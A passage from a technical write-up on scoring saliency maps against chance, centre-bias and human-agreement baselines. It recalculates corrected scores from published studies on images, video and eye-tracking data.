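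The area under the precision–recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall, is more sensitive to the top of the ranking than AUROC. For this map it is 0.09. Its chance score depends on ρ, because a random map's precision is about ρ at every budget. With chance at 0.01, the corrected area is 0.08, compared with 0.90 for AUROC. A paper that reports only one of these scores can therefore make the same ranking look nearly perfect or nearly worthless.

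Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, report raw precision–recall areas on three kinds of medical image. Integrated gradients starting from a blank image scores 0.19 on pressure recordings of the oesophagus, 0.12 on chest X-rays and 0.39 on brain scans. These scores can't be compared across datasets without the area fractions ρ. The mean squared errors in the same table, between 0.015 and 0.045, suggest that the targets are small, since a blank map would have an error equal to ρ. If so, subtracting chance would change these scores only slightly, though it would greatly change scores on ordinary photographs, where ρ is often above 0.3.

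The correction gives chance and ideal maps the same scores at every target size, but for maps in between, the corrected precision–recall area still depends on target size. Suppose two maps separate target from background equally well, with the share of the target above any threshold equal to the fourth root of the share of the background above it. Both have an AUROC of 0.8. If one target has ρ = 0.2 and the other ρ = 0.6, the precision–recall areas are 0.65 and 0.88, and the corrected areas are 0.56 and 0.69.

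The chance score of "about ρ" is also only accurate for images with many pixels. The usual calculation averages the precision at each target pixel in the ranking, and for n target pixels among N its exact expectation under random ordering is

(n − 1)/(N − 1) + (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N)(N − n) / (N(N − 1))

For the 20-pixel dog image this is 0.31, well above ρ = 0.20. For a 224 × 224 image the difference is about 0.0002.

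### Maps coarser than their targets

Many popular methods, including Grad-CAM and Score-CAM, compute their maps at a late layer of the network and then enlarge them. For a 224 × 224 image, that layer often has 7 × 7 cells, each covering 32 × 32 pixels. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, point out that such a map can't show detail finer than a cell, so the number of cells a target occupies limits the precision of any method working at that layer. They predicted that adding finer layers would help mainly with targets smaller than about four cells, which is 8 per cent of the image on a 7 × 7 grid. Their tests on brain tumours and Pascal VOC photographs supported this. Combining layers raised pointing-game accuracy by 21 percentage points for the smallest objects and 1 point for the largest.

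The number of cells is a useful guide to the ceiling, but the target's shape and position on the grid also affect it. The table gives the best scores any 7 × 7 map could achieve if the enlargement copied each cell's value to all its pixels.

| Target in a 224 × 224 image | ρ | Best energy score | Best rank accuracy | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 square inside one cell | 0.005 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.99 |
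| Full-height pole, 20 pixels wide, inside one column of cells | 0.089 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| The same pole, centred on the line between two columns | 0.089 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| 128 × 128 square, half a cell off the grid | 0.327 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.95 |

The pole's area is larger than four cells, yet moving it sideways by a few pixels halves the best possible energy score. The small square's best possible score is 0.25 on two metrics but close to 1 on AUROC, because the pixels it can't be separated from are a tiny part of the background. The large square contains nine whole cells, so a map that highlights only those cells gets a perfect energy score. But a map still can't rank every pixel correctly, because the square's edges run through the middle of cells.

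Zhang and colleagues widened the target by 15 pixels on each side, which raises these maximum scores. If the small square sits at the centre of its cell, the widened square covers the entire cell, and the best energy score becomes 1. Widening also makes the chance score eight times as high, raising it from 0.005 to 0.042.

Most software enlarges maps by interpolating smoothly between cells, which changes the ceilings again. For a small square at the centre of its cell, a single lit cell becomes a smooth peak over the square. Rank accuracy can then reach at least 0.85 instead of 0.25, because the highest pixels are in the right place. The best energy score drops from 0.25 to 0.19, because the peak spreads into neighbouring cells. The evaluator therefore has to compute the ceiling with the same enlargement as the real maps:

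1. For the energy score, set one cell to 1 and the rest to 0, enlarge the map and score it. Repeat for every cell. The highest result is the exact ceiling for maps without negative values, because the energy score of any such map is a weighted average of the single-cell scores.
2. For rank accuracy and AUROC with copied cells, give each cell a value equal to the fraction of its area that the target covers. Ranking cells by this fraction is the best possible order, so the resulting score is the exact ceiling.
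3. For interpolated maps, or for intersection over union, enlarge the same coverage map and score it. The result is a score that a map of this resolution can achieve, so the true ceiling is at least as high.

Shelhamer, Long and Darrell used a version of the last procedure in *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2016). They shrank the true object masks of Pascal VOC images, enlarged them again and computed the mean intersection over union with the originals.

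| Reduction factor | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean intersection over union, per cent | 98.5 | 96.4 | 92.8 | 86.1 | 73.3 | 50.9 |

The factor counts pixels per cell, so it must be converted before comparison with a saliency map. A typical Pascal VOC photograph is about 500 pixels wide and 375 high. Stretching a 7 × 7 grid over it gives cells about 71 pixels wide and 54 high, so the relevant ceiling is near 73 per cent, although the network's own cells are 32 pixels wide. Even this ceiling is too high for small objects, because the segmentation measure pools pixels over all images before dividing, which gives large objects more weight. Saliency evaluations usually average the score image by image.

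Whether to include the resolution ceiling in the correction depends on the comparison. For the pole between two columns, suppose a coarse map has an energy score of 0.30 and a full-resolution gradient map has 0.60. The coarse map's corrected score is 0.94 when measured against its own ceiling of 0.31, while the gradient map's is 0.56 when measured against 1. But the gradient map puts twice as large a share of its attribution on the pole, so it is more useful for finding the pole. Comparisons between methods therefore need the same ideal score for every method. With an ideal score of 1 for both, the coarse map has a corrected score of 0.23 and the gradient map has 0.56. The coarse map's ceiling on the same scale is 0.25. Including this ceiling as an extra row in the results shows that almost all of the coarse map's shortfall comes from its grid, so a finer layer is likely to help more than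 a better way of weighting the same cells.

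## Choosing the random map, with a published table corrected

Correcting against independent noise removes the advantage of a large target, but a saliency map can still score above noise without reflecting anything the model has learned. Photographers tend to put their subject near the middle of the frame, so a map that always highlights the middle often lands on the target. Objects also usually have more edges and texture than the lawn or sky behind them, so a map that traces edges does well too. To exclude these shortcuts, an evaluator can use a stricter map than noise as the zero point of the correction.

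| Reference map | Depends on | Advantage it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | Nothing | Large targets |
| Smoothed noise | The amount of blur | Large targets, and smoothness where the metric favours it |
| Centre map | The width of the blob | Targets near the middle |
| Average mask | Target regions in other images | Targets in their usual place |
| Edge detector | The image | Outlines and texture |
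| Map from a model with random weights | The image and the architecture | Whatever the architecture highlights before training |

### Noise and blur

Blurring the noise leaves its expected pointing and energy scores at ρ, provided the blur treats every pixel alike. But the scores vary more from one random map to the next, because neighbouring pixels are now correlated.

Blurring the random map changes the chance score itself when the metric turns a map into a box. Some evaluators threshold the map and draw a box around the largest connected patch. With independent noise, that patch is either a speck or nearly the whole image, depending on the threshold. Blurred noise gives patches of more realistic sizes.

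Evaluators often blur the real maps as well. In *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, Zhang and colleagues blurred the maps of three methods, which slightly improved their scores. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020) reports that stronger blurring improved gradient-based maps until the gain levelled off. A reference for blurred maps should be blurred in the same way.

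Many blurring routines treat everything outside the image as zero, which is called zero padding. A constant positive map blurred this way keeps its full value in the middle but drops to about half at an edge and a quarter at a corner. Positive noise takes on the same shape under heavy blurring, so it becomes a weak centre map. Wrapping the blur around the borders avoids this. But if the real maps were blurred with zero padding, the noise should be too, so that the correction removes the centre bias the padding adds.

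### Centre maps and average masks

When Zhang and colleagues introduced the pointing game, they included a centre baseline that always points at the middle of the image. It hit the target 69.5 per cent of the time on Pascal VOC, where the average box covers only about a third of the image. Layer-wise relevance propagation scored 68.1 per cent on one network, which is worse than a baseline that uses neither the image nor the model. On COCO, which has smaller objects and uses their exact outlines as targets, the centre baseline scored 27.7 per cent and every method beat it.

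*Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) reran the pointing game with new code and got almost the same centre scores, 69.6 and 27.8. Deconvolution, an early method that projects a network's activations back onto the image, scored 67.5 on Pascal VOC with a VGG-16 network. Zhang and colleagues had reported 75.5 for an improved version, also with VGG-16. Corrected against the centre map, the earlier score becomes 0.20 and the newer one −0.07.

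In *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, Dabkowski and Gal used a central box covering half the image. Its error rate in locating ImageNet objects was 46.3 per cent, compared with 59.7 per cent for a box around the whole image. Two published methods, layer-wise relevance propagation (57.8 per cent) and class activation mapping (CAM, 48.1 per cent), did worse than the central box. CAM adds up a network's last feature maps, weighted by how much each one counts towards the class. Plain gradient maps had an error of 41.7 per cent, which gives a corrected score of 1 − 41.7/59.7 = 0.30 against the whole-image box, but only 1 − 41.7/46.3 = 0.10 against the central one.

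*Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) includes a centred blob as a standard baseline in its benchmark. The benchmark tests methods that learn to locate objects from image-level labels alone, on three networks and three datasets. Earlier papers had reported steady progress since CAM, but when every method had the same tuning budget and its own best threshold, the largest average improvement over CAM was 0.2 percentage points. On CUB, a dataset of bird photographs, 66 per cent of training runs with randomly chosen settings scored below the centred blob.

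CAM appears in three of these studies, so its published scores show how much the evaluation protocol matters. The last column is calculated from the published averages.

| Test of CAM | Centre reference, per cent | CAM, per cent | CAM corrected against centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC, pointing game | 69.5 | 80.8 | 0.37 |
| COCO, pointing game | 27.7 | 41.6 | 0.19 |
| ImageNet, boxes, 2017 comparison | 53.7 | 51.9 | −0.04 |
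| ImageNet, boxes, best threshold | 52.5 | 63.5 | 0.23 |
| CUB, boxes, best threshold | 59.7 | 68.8 | 0.23 |
| OpenImages, precision–recall area | 45.8 | 59.1 | 0.25 |

The two ImageNet comparisons used different networks and different ways of choosing the threshold, and CAM beat the centre in only one of them. Under the common protocol of Choe and colleagues, CAM's corrected score is nearly the same on all three datasets.

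Papers don't always report the width of a centre map. Choe and colleagues state that the width has no effect on their metrics. *On Label Granularity and Object Localization* (2022) notes that this holds for a continuous range of thresholds, because any centred blob can then produce a centred box of any size. In practice, evaluators try a fixed grid of thresholds, so each width gives a different set of boxes and a different score. The earlier description was incomplete, so the 2022 paper had to choose its own width, a standard deviation of a quarter of the image.

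The width of the centre blob affects its energy score even in principle. Let p be the share of images whose target contains a given pixel. The average energy score of any fixed map is the average of p over the image, weighted by the map. A very wide blob therefore scores the average fraction of the image that the target covers. A blob confined to the centre pixel scores the value of p there, which is also the centre map's pointing score. On Pascal VOC, centre maps can score from about 0.3 to about 0.7, depending on their width.

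The average mask is the map of p, estimated from other images. Its highest pixel is the best fixed guess in the pointing game. On the energy score, a map with all its attribution on that pixel would score higher than the average mask, so the average mask isn't the strictest reference for that score.

Average masks suit medical images because the anatomy is in roughly the same place in each one. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) averaged the boxes that marked pneumonia on their training and validation X-rays, then scored this average mask on new X-rays. Its area under the precision–recall curve was 0.465, higher than seven of the eight saliency methods. The exception was XRAI, which assigns attributions to whole regions and scored 0.519. The lowest method scored 0.160. If we rescale the scores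 so that the average mask is 0 and the ideal is 1, XRAI scores 0.10 and the lowest method scores −0.57. On collapsed lungs, the average mask scored 0.142 and XRAI scored 0.224, which again gives XRAI a corrected score of 0.10.

### References that use the image

An edge detector's output depends on the image but not on the model. If a saliency method scores no higher than the detector, its agreement with the target may come from outlines alone. In *A Random CNN Sees Objects*, Cao and Wu (2021) report a related baseline, EdgeBox, which uses edges to propose object boxes. EdgeBox located 31.8 per cent of ImageNet objects, while a box around the whole image located 38.8 per cent. On bird photographs, where the objects are smaller, EdgeBox located 32.7 per cent and the whole-image box 19.1 per cent. EdgeBox can therefore be a stricter or more lenient reference than the whole-image box, depending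 on the dataset.

A method that scores above the centre map may still be responding only to edges. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* reports OpenImages averages of 54.2 for guided backpropagation and 46.7 for the centre map, which gives a corrected score of 0.14. It nevertheless conjectures that guided backpropagation highlights edges and doesn't explain the model's decision.

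Random weights give a reference that includes both the image and the architecture. Cao and Wu added up the last feature maps of a ResNet-50, kept the positions above the mean and drew a box around them. This located 51.9 per cent of ImageNet objects with trained weights and 48.2 per cent with random weights, so the untrained network had almost three quarters of the trained network's lead over the whole-image box. They suggest that backgrounds have less texture than objects and that the network's activation function tends to switch off regions with little texture. Replacing that function with one that doesn't do this cut the untrained score to 36.6 per cent.

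The result depends heavily on the saliency method. CAM, which also uses the classifier's final weights, fell from 52.9 to 33.8 per cent when all the weights were random. The evaluator therefore has to compute this reference for each combination of method and architecture, and average over several sets of random weights.

A common sanity check compares the trained and untrained networks' maps with each other. It doesn't provide the reference score, because two very different maps can both fall on the object. Arun and colleagues ran this check and also compared both sets of maps with the boxes. On pneumonia, SmoothGrad maps from the random-weight network agreed with the boxes better than those from the trained network, and integrated gradients showed no significant difference. XRAI's maps changed too little after randomisation to pass the sanity check, but they located the abnormality significantly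 better with trained weights.

Subtracting the random-weight score can also give a faithful map a low score. If a trained network still responds mainly to textured regions, a faithful map should highlight them, and the untrained network's map will look much the same. The corrected score will then be low because training added little to the localisation, even though the map represents the model accurately.

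### The READ results in space

The October 2026 study of READ by Trędowicz and colleagues includes both a random map and a centre map, so its results can be corrected against either one. The spatial test used 300 clips of people handling objects, with boxes around the hands and objects in 4,645 frames. The network was the small version of VideoMamba, which processes a video as one long sequence of patches. Besides READ and integrated gradients, the study tested Layer-CAM, which combines a layer's activations with its gradients, and MambaLRP, an adaptation of layer-wise relevance propagation to this type of network.

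| Published averages | Pointing | Energy | Overlap of top 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Centre map | 0.70 | not given | 0.32 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| READ | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| MambaLRP | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.35 |

The overlap is the intersection over union between the target and the top quarter of the map. The corrected scores below come from these rounded averages, and correcting each clip separately could give different values.

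| Calculated from the averages | Pointing, against random | Pointing, against centre | Energy, against random | Overlap, against random | Overlap, against centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre map | 0.46 | 0 | – | 0.41 | 0 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.39 | −0.13 | 0.37 | 0.31 | −0.16 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.16 | −0.42 |
| READ | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| MambaLRP | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.16 |

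For pointing, Layer-CAM's corrected score is (0.66 − 0.44)/(1 − 0.44) = 0.39 against the random map and (0.66 − 0.70)/(1 − 0.70) = −0.13 against the centre map. The first score means that Layer-CAM covers about two fifths of the distance from chance to a perfect score, but the centre map, which is just a fixed blob, covers slightly more.

Changing the zero point stretches and shifts all the averages together, so the order of the methods is the same in both pointing columns, but the distances between them change. READ's corrected score is 80 per cent of MambaLRP's when the random map is the zero point and 55 per cent when the centre map is.

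READ leads on energy, and MambaLRP leads on the other two metrics. The study doesn't give an energy score for the centre map, but a centre map with all its attribution on one cell would score about 0.70, the same as in the pointing game. With 0.70 as the reference, READ would still have a corrected energy score of 0.53 and MambaLRP 0.37, but Layer-CAM would fall to −0.07 and integrated gradients to −0.20. The study's own centre map is much wider, with half its attribution spread over 36 per cent of the cells, so its energy score is probably closer to 0.49 than to 0.70.

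The overlap columns need a ceiling below 1. If every target covered 0.49 of its clip, the best possible overlap would be 0.25/0.49 = 0.51, which is the ideal score used in the table. Targets of varying size would raise the average ceiling. For example, an even mix of targets covering 0.29 and 0.69 of the clip would be consistent with the random map's score of 0.19 and have a ceiling of 0.61. READ's corrected overlap against random would then drop from 0.44 to 0.33. Under either ceiling, READ barely beats the centre map, because their raw scores of 0.33 and 0.32 could be almost equal before rounding.

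A random map has the same expected score for pointing and energy, but the table's random row lists 0.44 for pointing and 0.49 for energy. If each of the 4,645 frames had its own random map, the standard error of the pointing score would be at most 0.007, far too small to explain the gap. The gap could come from reusing one random map for a whole clip, or from a difference in how the two metrics convert boxes to patches. If the pointing reference were also 0.49, Layer-CAM's corrected pointing score would be 0.33 instead of 0.39, and READ's would be 0.63 instead of 0.66.

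Sampling error also makes the scores in the centre column uncertain. Frames from the same clip look alike, so the effective sample may be nearer 300 than 4,645. The standard error of a raw score of 0.70 would then be about 0.026, or 0.09 after dividing by the 0.30 gap between the centre map and the ideal. Layer-CAM's −0.13 is therefore weak evidence that it does worse than the centre map, but good evidence that any advantage is small. It scores −0.20 on the medium network, but that result comes from the same clips, so it isn't independent evidence. Integrated gradients scores 0.13, 0 and 0.07 on the three network sizes, and READ scores 0.47, 0.37 and 0.47.

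### For and against a strict zero

Comparing a method with the centre map shows whether it does better than guessing the middle of the image, which a comparison with noise can't show. Someone who uses saliency maps to find objects already knows that objects tend to be in the middle, so a method is useful to them only if it improves on that guess. The centre map also takes almost no computation and is the same for every method. Without it, every method would look better on a new dataset with more centred objects.

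But a map that scores the same as the centre map may still contain information. In the READ study, integrated gradients and the centre map each hit 70 per cent of the frames, but they may have hit different ones. And if a model relies on a centred object, a faithful map will agree with the centre map and get no credit under the strict correction.

Zhang and colleagues' difficult subset, which has small targets and distracting objects, separates the two cases better. On Pascal VOC, the centre map fell from 69.5 per cent on the full set to 42.6 on this subset, while gradient maps on VGG-16 fell from 76.0 to 56.8, so their lead grew from 6.5 points to 14.2. In the 2019 rerun, deconvolution on VGG-16 scored below the centre map on the full set but slightly above it on the difficult one, at 44.2 against 42.4. An evaluator with frame-by-frame results could also report each method's hit rate on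 the frames that the centre map misses.

In the pointing game, the corrected score is undefined for any input where the strict reference, the centre map, hits the target, and a single random draw has the same problem. The strict reference can therefore serve as a zero point only for an average over the dataset, whereas the expected score of random noise works for each input separately.

For these reasons, expected noise is the better zero point for the formula, and the stricter references are better as extra rows on the same scale. This loses nothing. If c is a method's corrected score against random and c₀ is the centre map's, then

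corrected score against centre = (c − c₀) / (1 − c₀)

For READ's pointing score, this gives (0.66 − 0.46)/(1 − 0.46) = 0.37, as in the table. Readers can use the same conversion with an average mask or a random-weight map as the reference, depending on their purpose.

### The same study in time

The centre map is a strict reference in spatial tests, but it is the most lenient one in the temporal test of Trędowicz and colleagues. Its pointing score was 0.073 on the 300 instructional clips from the COIN dataset that have marked steps, where the expected chance score is 0.50. That expected score is a steadier reference than the study's single random draws.

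Almost any method would look good if the centre map's score were used as zero. On the smallest network, integrated gradients had a pointing score of 0.470, which corrects to −0.06 against the expected chance score and 0.43 against the centre map. READ's score of 0.593 corrects to 0.19 and 0.56 respectively.

The energy score needs no such choice, because the random map scored 0.50 on all three networks.

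| Energy score in time | Raw, tiny / small / medium network | Corrected against 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-CAM | 0.454 / 0.344 / 0.377 | −0.09 / −0.31 / −0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.500 / 0.502 / 0.500 | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 |
| MambaLRP | 0.565 / 0.550 / 0.557 | 0.13 / 0.10 / 0.11 |
| READ | 0.606 / 0.595 / 0.597 | 0.21 / 0.19 / 0.19 |

READ is the best method on this test, but its corrected score is only about a quarter of the 0.73 it reached in space on the small network. The raw scores of 0.60 and 0.86 make the difference look much smaller. The datasets also differ, so the gap reflects the two tasks more than it reflects READ.

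The centre map's score of 0.073 probably comes from how ties are broken, not from anything about the middle of the clip. The map highlights the same central patch in every frame, so all its frames tie, and a sorting routine that breaks ties in order would return the first one. If each step were one continuous interval, with lengths spread evenly from 6 to 26 of the 32 frames and random starting points, the first frame would lie in the step in 7 per cent of clips, close to the published score. With ties broken at random, the expected score would be 0.50.

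A true centre map in time would always point at the middle frame, and it could be a very strict reference because any interval longer than half the clip contains that frame. Under the same assumptions, the middle frame would lie in the step in about 75 per cent of clips, well above READ's best score of 0.593. The actual figure depends on where the steps fall in COIN, but it can be computed from the annotations alone.

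A fixed preference for certain frames can also push a method's score below chance. VideoMamba reads the first frame's patches last, just before its output, which biases some saliency methods towards that frame. Layer-CAM on the small network ranked the first frame highest in 71.7 per cent of COIN clips, and its pointing score was 0.177. If the first frame lies in the step 7.3 per cent of the time, Layer-CAM's hit rate on the remaining clips was about 0.44. Most of its shortfall therefore comes from a bias towards a frame that is usually outside the step. The same bias would raise its score in a dataset whose steps began at the first frame.

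Trędowicz and colleagues exposed this kind of positional bias by running the trained network on 40 clips of pure noise. For the version trained on the object-handling videos, frame scores correlated with frame number at −0.72 for MambaLRP and 0.07 for READ. Scoring maps from such noise clips against the real step annotations would give each method its own zero point that includes its positional bias.

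## Using agreement between people as the ceiling

An evaluator can calculate the ideal score for a box or an outline from the target's size and the map's resolution, but has to measure it when the target is where people look, because people disagree. Eye trackers record fixations, the pauses in which the eyes rest on one place. Two people viewing the same photograph fixate partly different places, so no single map can fit both of them perfectly.

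Some researchers compare a network's own saliency maps with human gaze. Others build models only to predict gaze and also call the predictions saliency maps, although these maps don't explain any network's output. Both groups use the same scores, most commonly AUROC, with fixated locations as positives and locations drawn at random from the whole image as negatives.

In this example, fixations spread evenly within each of three parts of a photograph.

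| Part | Share of area | Share of fixations | Share of fixations on other photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Corner with a ball | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Rest | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

The best map ranks the parts by fixations per unit of area, so the middle comes first, then the corner, then the rest. A fixation in the middle outranks three quarters of the comparison places and ties with the others, so it scores 0.875, counting each tie as half. A fixation in the corner scores 0.675 and one in the rest scores 0.30. The best possible AUROC is therefore 0.50 × 0.875 + 0.20 × 0.675 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.66. A map with an AUROC of 0.60 has a corrected score of 0.20 if the ideal is set at 1, but 0.62 if it is set at this best possible AUROC.

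### Measuring the ceiling

Nobody knows the true shares for a real photograph, so evaluators measure how well some viewers predict others. The split-half method works as follows:

1. Divide the viewers of an image at random into two equal groups.
2. Blur the first group's fixations into a map.
3. Score this map against the second group's fixations, using the same metric and code as for the models.
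4. Repeat with new splits, and average over splits and images.

The leave-one-person-out method puts more people behind the map:

1. Set one viewer aside.
2. Build a map from all the other viewers.
3. Score it against the fixations of the viewer set aside.
4. Repeat for every viewer and average.

Leaving one person out usually gives a higher AUROC ceiling than splitting the same panel in half, because it uses more viewers to build the map, which improves the map. It also leaves fewer viewers in the target, but AUROC is an average over fixations, so this makes the score less steady and hardly changes its expected value. Both ceilings are still too low, because a finite panel gives a noisy map.

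Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, estimated the score of an infinite panel of viewers from 300 photographs, each viewed for two seconds by 39 people. They used groups of 1 to 19 viewers to predict other groups of the same size, fitted a power curve to the scores, and took its limit, an AUROC of 0.92, as the estimate. A map from one viewer scored 0.80 against all the others.

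They also used these limits to compare metrics. When they deleted three quarters of the salient pixels from a perfect map, its AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.67. That loss is 60 per cent of the distance from ceiling to chance, (0.92 − 0.67)/(0.92 − 0.50), so the corrected score is 40 per cent.

### Removing the habit of looking at the middle

Photographers tend to centre their subjects, which makes a centre map a strict reference for object boxes. Viewers also tend to look near the middle, whatever the picture shows. In the data of Bylinskii and colleagues, a fixed central blob had an AUROC of 0.78, almost as high as the map from a real viewer of the same image. Researchers commonly remove the central blob's advantage in one of three ways.

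For shuffled AUROC, the evaluator draws the comparison places from fixations on other images rather than from the whole image. Those fixations also cluster in the middle, so a centre map ranks fixated and comparison places about equally and scores close to 0.5.

Information gain replaces the ranking with probabilities. The map has to state how likely a fixation is at each place, and the evaluator compares it with a centre model at the places people fixated:

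information gain = average of log₂(map's probability / centre model's probability) over all fixations

The result is in bits per fixation, and 0 means the map predicts no better than the centre model. In the three-part example, a map with exactly the right shares gains 0.20 bits.

The margin over a centre map keeps the original metric and moves the zero point. The evaluator scores a centre map on the same fixations and subtracts its score from the model's. Dividing by the ceiling's own margin gives a corrected score:

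corrected score = (model − centre map) / (human ceiling − centre map)

The table shows the scores of Bylinskii and colleagues' baselines on these scales. The corrected columns are calculated from their averages, with 0.5 as chance and the infinite panel as the ideal.

| Map | AUROC | Corrected | Shuffled AUROC | Corrected | Information gain, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite panel | 0.92 | 1 | 0.81 | 1 | 2.50 |
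| One viewer | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.45 | −8.49 |
| Centre map | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Fixations from another image | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0 | −6.90 |
| Uniform map | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | −1.24 |

With the centre map as zero, the single viewer's corrected AUROC drops from 0.71 to (0.80 − 0.78)/(0.92 − 0.78) = 0.14. The same viewer's map scores far below a uniform map on information gain, because it has values near zero in many places where others look, and the logarithm of a value near zero is a large negative number. Information gain therefore suits only maps designed as probabilities.

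Shuffled AUROC has a different problem, which is that the fixation density is not its best-scoring map. *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy* (Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge, 2017) treats AUROC as a choice between two places, one fixated and one drawn for comparison. The best strategy is to pick the place with the higher ratio of fixation probability to comparison probability. The best map is therefore the fixation density for ordinary AUROC, and the fixation density divided by the density of fixations on other images for shuffled AUROC.

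In the example, these ratios are 0.83 for the middle, 4 for the corner and 0.86 for the rest. The best map for shuffled AUROC therefore ranks the middle lowest, although half of all fixations land there. That map scores 0.58, while the ideal map for ordinary AUROC scores 0.48, which is below chance. Shuffled AUROC thus penalises a model for correctly predicting that people look at the middle. Information gain avoids this because its best map is the fixation density itself.

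### A captioning experiment with 49 viewers

Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, trained four networks to caption images. Each network had an encoder, which turns the image into features, and a decoder, which writes the words. The encoder was either a convolutional network (CNN) or a vision transformer (ViT), and the decoder was either a transformer or an LSTM (an older recurrent design). The saliency maps were the decoder's attention weights, which set how much each of 196 image patches contributes to the next word.

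For 200 photographs containing people, 27 viewers said what someone in the picture was paying attention to (the social task), and 22 described the scene (the description task). The networks captioned the same photographs for both tasks. The main score was the rank correlation between a network's map and each viewer's gaze map, divided by the average correlation between pairs of viewers. This average, used as the ceiling, was 0.272 for the social task and 0.248 for the description task. The LSTM networks reached 81 to 89 per cent of the ceiling and the transformer networks 47 to 74 per cent.

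Christian and colleagues repeated the comparison with five other metrics and a split-half ceiling averaged over 20 splits. For AUROC and shuffled AUROC, they subtracted 0.5 before dividing by the ceiling, which is the general correction with a measured score as the ideal. The LSTM networks did better than the transformer networks that shared their encoder in all 20 comparisons.

But a centre prior, the average gaze map from the other 199 images, reached 74 per cent of the main ceiling on the social task and 94 per cent on the description task. The second figure is higher than that of any of the four networks. To remove the centre's contribution, they used a partial correlation, where m, v and c stand for the model's map, the viewer's map and the centre prior:

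partial correlation = (r_mv − r_mc · r_cv) / √((1 − r_mc²)(1 − r_cv²))

They recomputed the human ceiling in the same way, which lowered it to 0.237 and 0.203.

| Per cent of human ceiling | Social, before | Social, after | Description, before | Description, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre prior | 74 | −2 | 94 | −3 |
| GBVS, a classical contrast detector | 76 | 20 | 92 | 21 |
| CNN with LSTM | 89 | 68 | 89 | 54 |
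| ViT with LSTM | 81 | 66 | 83 | 63 |
| CNN with transformer | 74 | 54 | 61 | 48 |
| ViT with transformer | 57 | 52 | 48 | 36 |
| Molmo 7B-D, a large pretrained model | 86 | 78 | 94 | 89 |

The correction removes the centre prior's score, as it should, and most of GBVS's score, because GBVS's maps were nearly identical to the centre prior. It also moves the ViT with an LSTM ahead of the CNN with an LSTM on the description task. The CNN's maps followed the centre more closely. The LSTM networks still lead, but by a smaller margin.

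Rank correlation also doesn't measure how sharply a map is focused. The LSTM networks spread their attention almost evenly over about 195 of the 196 patches, while people's gaze covered the equivalent of 18 to 26.

### News images on a webcam

Removing the centre changed the result even more in *Human versus Computer Vision* (Sirotkina, August 2026), which compared gaze-prediction models with 2,993 US adults. Each person viewed 16 to 28 news images for five seconds each while a webcam recorded their gaze. Sirotkina tested four deep networks trained on human attention and two classical detectors that respond to image contrast, then repeated the test on 250 photographs from a laboratory dataset with 15 viewers.

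| | News, AUROC | News, shuffled AUROC | Laboratory, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre map | 0.715 | 0.502 | 0.828 |
| Deep networks | 0.681–0.692 | 0.534–0.543 | 0.878–0.905 |
| Classical detectors | 0.549–0.563 | 0.513–0.522 | 0.643–0.678 |
| Map from other viewers | 0.735 | 0.547 | 0.912 |

On the news images, the centre map beats every model on ordinary AUROC. With 0.5 as zero and the other viewers as the ceiling, its corrected score is 0.91 and the best network's is 0.82. With the centre map as zero, the best network scores (0.692 − 0.715)/(0.735 − 0.715) = −1.15. This score is unstable because the centre map and the ceiling are only 0.020 apart, so a small error in either changes it a lot. On shuffled AUROC, all six models beat the centre map.

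The equipment also contributes to the low ceiling on the news images. For an image 30 degrees wide, the webcam's median error was 3.72 degrees of visual angle, compared with 0.76 in the laboratory. Measurement noise makes viewers seem to disagree more than they do. It lowers the models' scores too, so dividing them by a ceiling from the same recordings partly compensates for it.

Sirotkina also measured how the ceiling rises with the number of people whose data make up the map, using shuffled AUROC on 35 of the news images. Two of the deep networks, DeepGazeIIE and UNISAL, score 0.034 and 0.051 above the centre map. The last row gives the published percentages, and the percentages in the other rows are calculated from the rounded scores.

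| Viewers behind the map | Their shuffled AUROC | Margin over centre map | DeepGazeIIE, share of margin | UNISAL, share of margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.517 | 0.015 | 227% | 340% |
| 8 | 0.533 | 0.031 | 110% | 165% |
| 32 | 0.542 | 0.040 | 85% | 128% |
| 128 | 0.549 | 0.047 | 72% | 109% |
| 256 | 0.550 | 0.049 | 71% | 106% |

DeepGazeIIE would have appeared to predict gaze better than people do if only eight viewers had been used per image, but with 256 viewers it achieves about 70 per cent of people's improvement over the centre map. The classical detectors achieve 49 and 28 per cent.

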